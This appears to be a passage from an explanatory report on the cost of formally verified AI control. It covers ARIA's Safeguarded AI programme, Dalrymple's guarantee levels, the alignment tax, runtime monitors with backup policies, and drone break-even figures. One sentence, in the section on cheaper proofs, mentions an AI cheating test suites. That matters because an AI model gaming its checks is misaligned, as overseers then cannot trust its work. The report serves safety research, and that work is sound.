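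When the interviewer asked what the approach would cost a large AI company, Dalrymple guessed that *pre-training*, the first and broadest stage of training a large model, would not need to change much. He expected *post-training*, which adapts the model to its tasks, to be different but probably more cost-effective. He reasoned that a company can get more feedback from a formal verifier simply by using more computation, as it already can in mathematics and programming, whereas human feedback does not scale this way.

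This is a guess about large general models, and the measurements on small controllers neither confirm nor refute it. Könighofer and colleagues' drone learned in fewer steps with a shield, but Trainify's networks took longer to train than ordinary ones. Dalrymple also pointed out that a company could use a verifier to make its models more capable and then leave out the safety measures. Better post-training would therefore lower the cost of safe systems without giving them an advantage over unsafe ones.

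The extra computation needed also depends on how strong the guarantee has to be. Dalrymple's document uses a scale from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper he co-wrote. The programme planned to work on these levels of the scale.

| Level | What the verifier provides |
|---|---|
| V6 | Consistent reasoning about probabilities in a model, usually by approximation |
| V7 | The same, with a search for the worst case wherever the model leaves something open |
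| V8 | Estimates with a known limit on their error after a practical amount of computation |
| V9 | A sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, with a proof that another program can check |

The certificates of Žikelić and colleagues are meant to reach V9, while bounds from a fixed number of random runs are closer to V8. Under an earlier version of the document, only sound bounds qualified. After consulting experts, Dalrymple widened the programme to accept V7 and V8 as well. This makes a guarantee easier to obtain, but two systems with a "quantitative safety guarantee" may now have very different evidence behind them.

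Checking every case before deployment can take exponential computation, so Dalrymple's document allows a fast verifier to check actions during operation, with a backup policy that takes over when a check fails. This moves part of the computation from C_check to C_run.

### The alignment tax

People in AI safety use the term *alignment tax* for the money, time or capability that a developer gives up to make a system safe. The main economic objection to Safeguarded AI is that this tax would be too high. Dalrymple writes in its founding document that very little research goes into quantitative guarantees because most people think such guarantees will not work, or will take too long and add too little value compared with using the most advanced models directly.

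He largely agrees that the approach has limits. He told the Future of Life Institute that the biggest cost would be a different business model. A chatbot company has one product for everybody, while verified systems need a separate model and specification for each use, along with new user interfaces and several layers of verification. He said only a minority of economically valuable work can be specified in enough detail, or would be worth specifying. The approach could produce an agent that makes one kind of medicine, for example, but not a general-purpose remote worker.

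Each narrow use has its own F in the break-even formula. A general model's development cost is spread over all its users, but the cost of the model and specification for a verified bioreactor controller must be recovered from bioreactors alone. Verification can therefore be worth the cost for a national electricity grid but not for many smaller tasks that an unverified system could do with no extra modelling.

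Competition makes the problem harder, since a company that verifies its systems may lose business to one that does not. Dalrymple used a simple game-theoretic model to ask when rivals would agree to use their most powerful AI only with guarantees. He aimed for a research path that would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI along the way. He estimated that people currently expect 30 years and 3 percent, and hoped that a successful programme would shift those expectations to 13 years and 6 percent. He assumed that the reality would be better still, at 10 years and 20 percent. These figures are illustrative, not measured, and the times for pendulums and quadrotors are no evidence for or against them.

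It is also uncertain whether the technical part is feasible. Nora Ammann, who now directs the programme, accepts in its second founding document, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that directly proving that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable". She hopes to get around this with learned certificates.

### ARIA's change of course

The most direct test of the second claim on Dalrymple's list never took place. In June 2025, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals, offered a single grant of £18 million, out of a total of £59 million, for all the programme's machine learning. The recipient had to be a British non-profit with strong security and bring at least £3.6 million in outside funding. Its tasks would have included training policies that were easy to verify and performed well.

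ARIA dropped the grant that autumn, close to the deadline for applications. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, an interview ARIA published in November 2025, Dalrymple said every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general AI models would soon have many of the abilities the grant was meant to develop. He had also come to think it more likely than not that no applicant would succeed.

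ARIA made the decision because it expected others to do the machine learning anyway, so the decision is weak evidence about the computational cost of verified control. ARIA did not report that the cost of proofs was too high or show that it was acceptable.

The £18 million went to tools that let AI agents write and check formal models and proofs. Ammann says the programme also changed direction because international agreement to put powerful AI behind verified safeguards had become less likely, so it turned to making society more resilient. Its first applications are now in cybersecurity. Control of physical systems, including those that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup, remains a later goal.

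In the new plan, AI would search for certificates and a small trusted program would check them. The plan relies on checking taking far less computation than searching. Measurements by Li and colleagues support this for systems with two state variables, but checking their four-variable cart-pole took 21 hours, about ten times as long as the search.

Part of the difference is in what counts as a certificate. Dalrymple's document defines it as an answer with enough extra information for a very simple program to confirm it. A neural Lyapunov function alone does not meet that standard, because confirming it requires a long branch-and-bound search. The verifier could save a record of that search, and a second program could then check only the final boxes. When each split cuts a box in two, a search that ends with L boxes has computed 2L − 1 bounds, so skipping the intermediate boxes saves just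 under half the work. The cart-pole check would still take more than 10 hours. Also storing the best bounding lines for each box could save more time, because the second program would not have to search for them, but the first check would take as long as before.

### Cheaper proofs and continuous control

Human labour has limited formal verification of software more than computation has. Ammann cites an American military research programme, HACMS, in which verified components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, including on a helicopter with people on board. But the effort of writing such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system. AI could reduce that effort. Ammann notes that an AI model rewrote a 16,000-line bioinformatics program by itself, a task that might take a person 2 to 17 weeks. In the interview with ARIA, Dalrymple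 adds that a proof checker is harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case.

For continuous control, AI could reduce several kinds of work that the overhead ratio leaves out. It could translate equations of motion into a verifier's language, draft specifications, and write algebraic proofs like the one for Fulton and Platzer's car. It could also help build better verifiers, as it did with Vibecheck.

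AI does not automatically reduce the number of boxes a verifier has to bound. A program's source code describes its behaviour almost completely, and a proof can often cover a loop of any length with a single argument. A neural controller has no such structure for a person or an AI to exploit, so verifiers cover its state space piece by piece, and writing proofs faster would not have shortened the cart-pole check.

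A better certificate might reduce the number of boxes to check. If AI found a function with bounds tight enough to double the width of every box, the number would fall by a factor of 16 with four state variables and 4,096 with twelve. Verification is NP-complete, but that result concerns only the hardest networks, so it does not rule this out. Neither ARIA document reports such an improvement for a physical controller.

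The model still needs measurements. AI can quickly write down a drone's equations, but somebody has to fly the drone to find out how strongly wind affects it. People also have to decide whether the specification covers what they care about. Ammann expects this review to become more important as AI writes more of the proofs, because any remaining errors will be in the specifications and assumptions. Dalrymple told the Future of Life Institute that he imagined large teams in which each person approves small pieces, much as big software companies review code. This review is also a labour cost, and cheaper proofs may increase it by making more systems worth specifying.

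In the drone example, cutting all labour costs to a tenth reduces the price of the guarantee from £520,000 to about £56,000. The company would then break even at one preventable crash per 710,000 hours instead of one per 77,000. If the company also earned 20p less per flight hour with the verified policy, the lost earnings would come to £400,000, about seven times the cost of all the modelling, training and proofs. The company would still gain about £344,000, but only if the proof prevented all 40 crashes.
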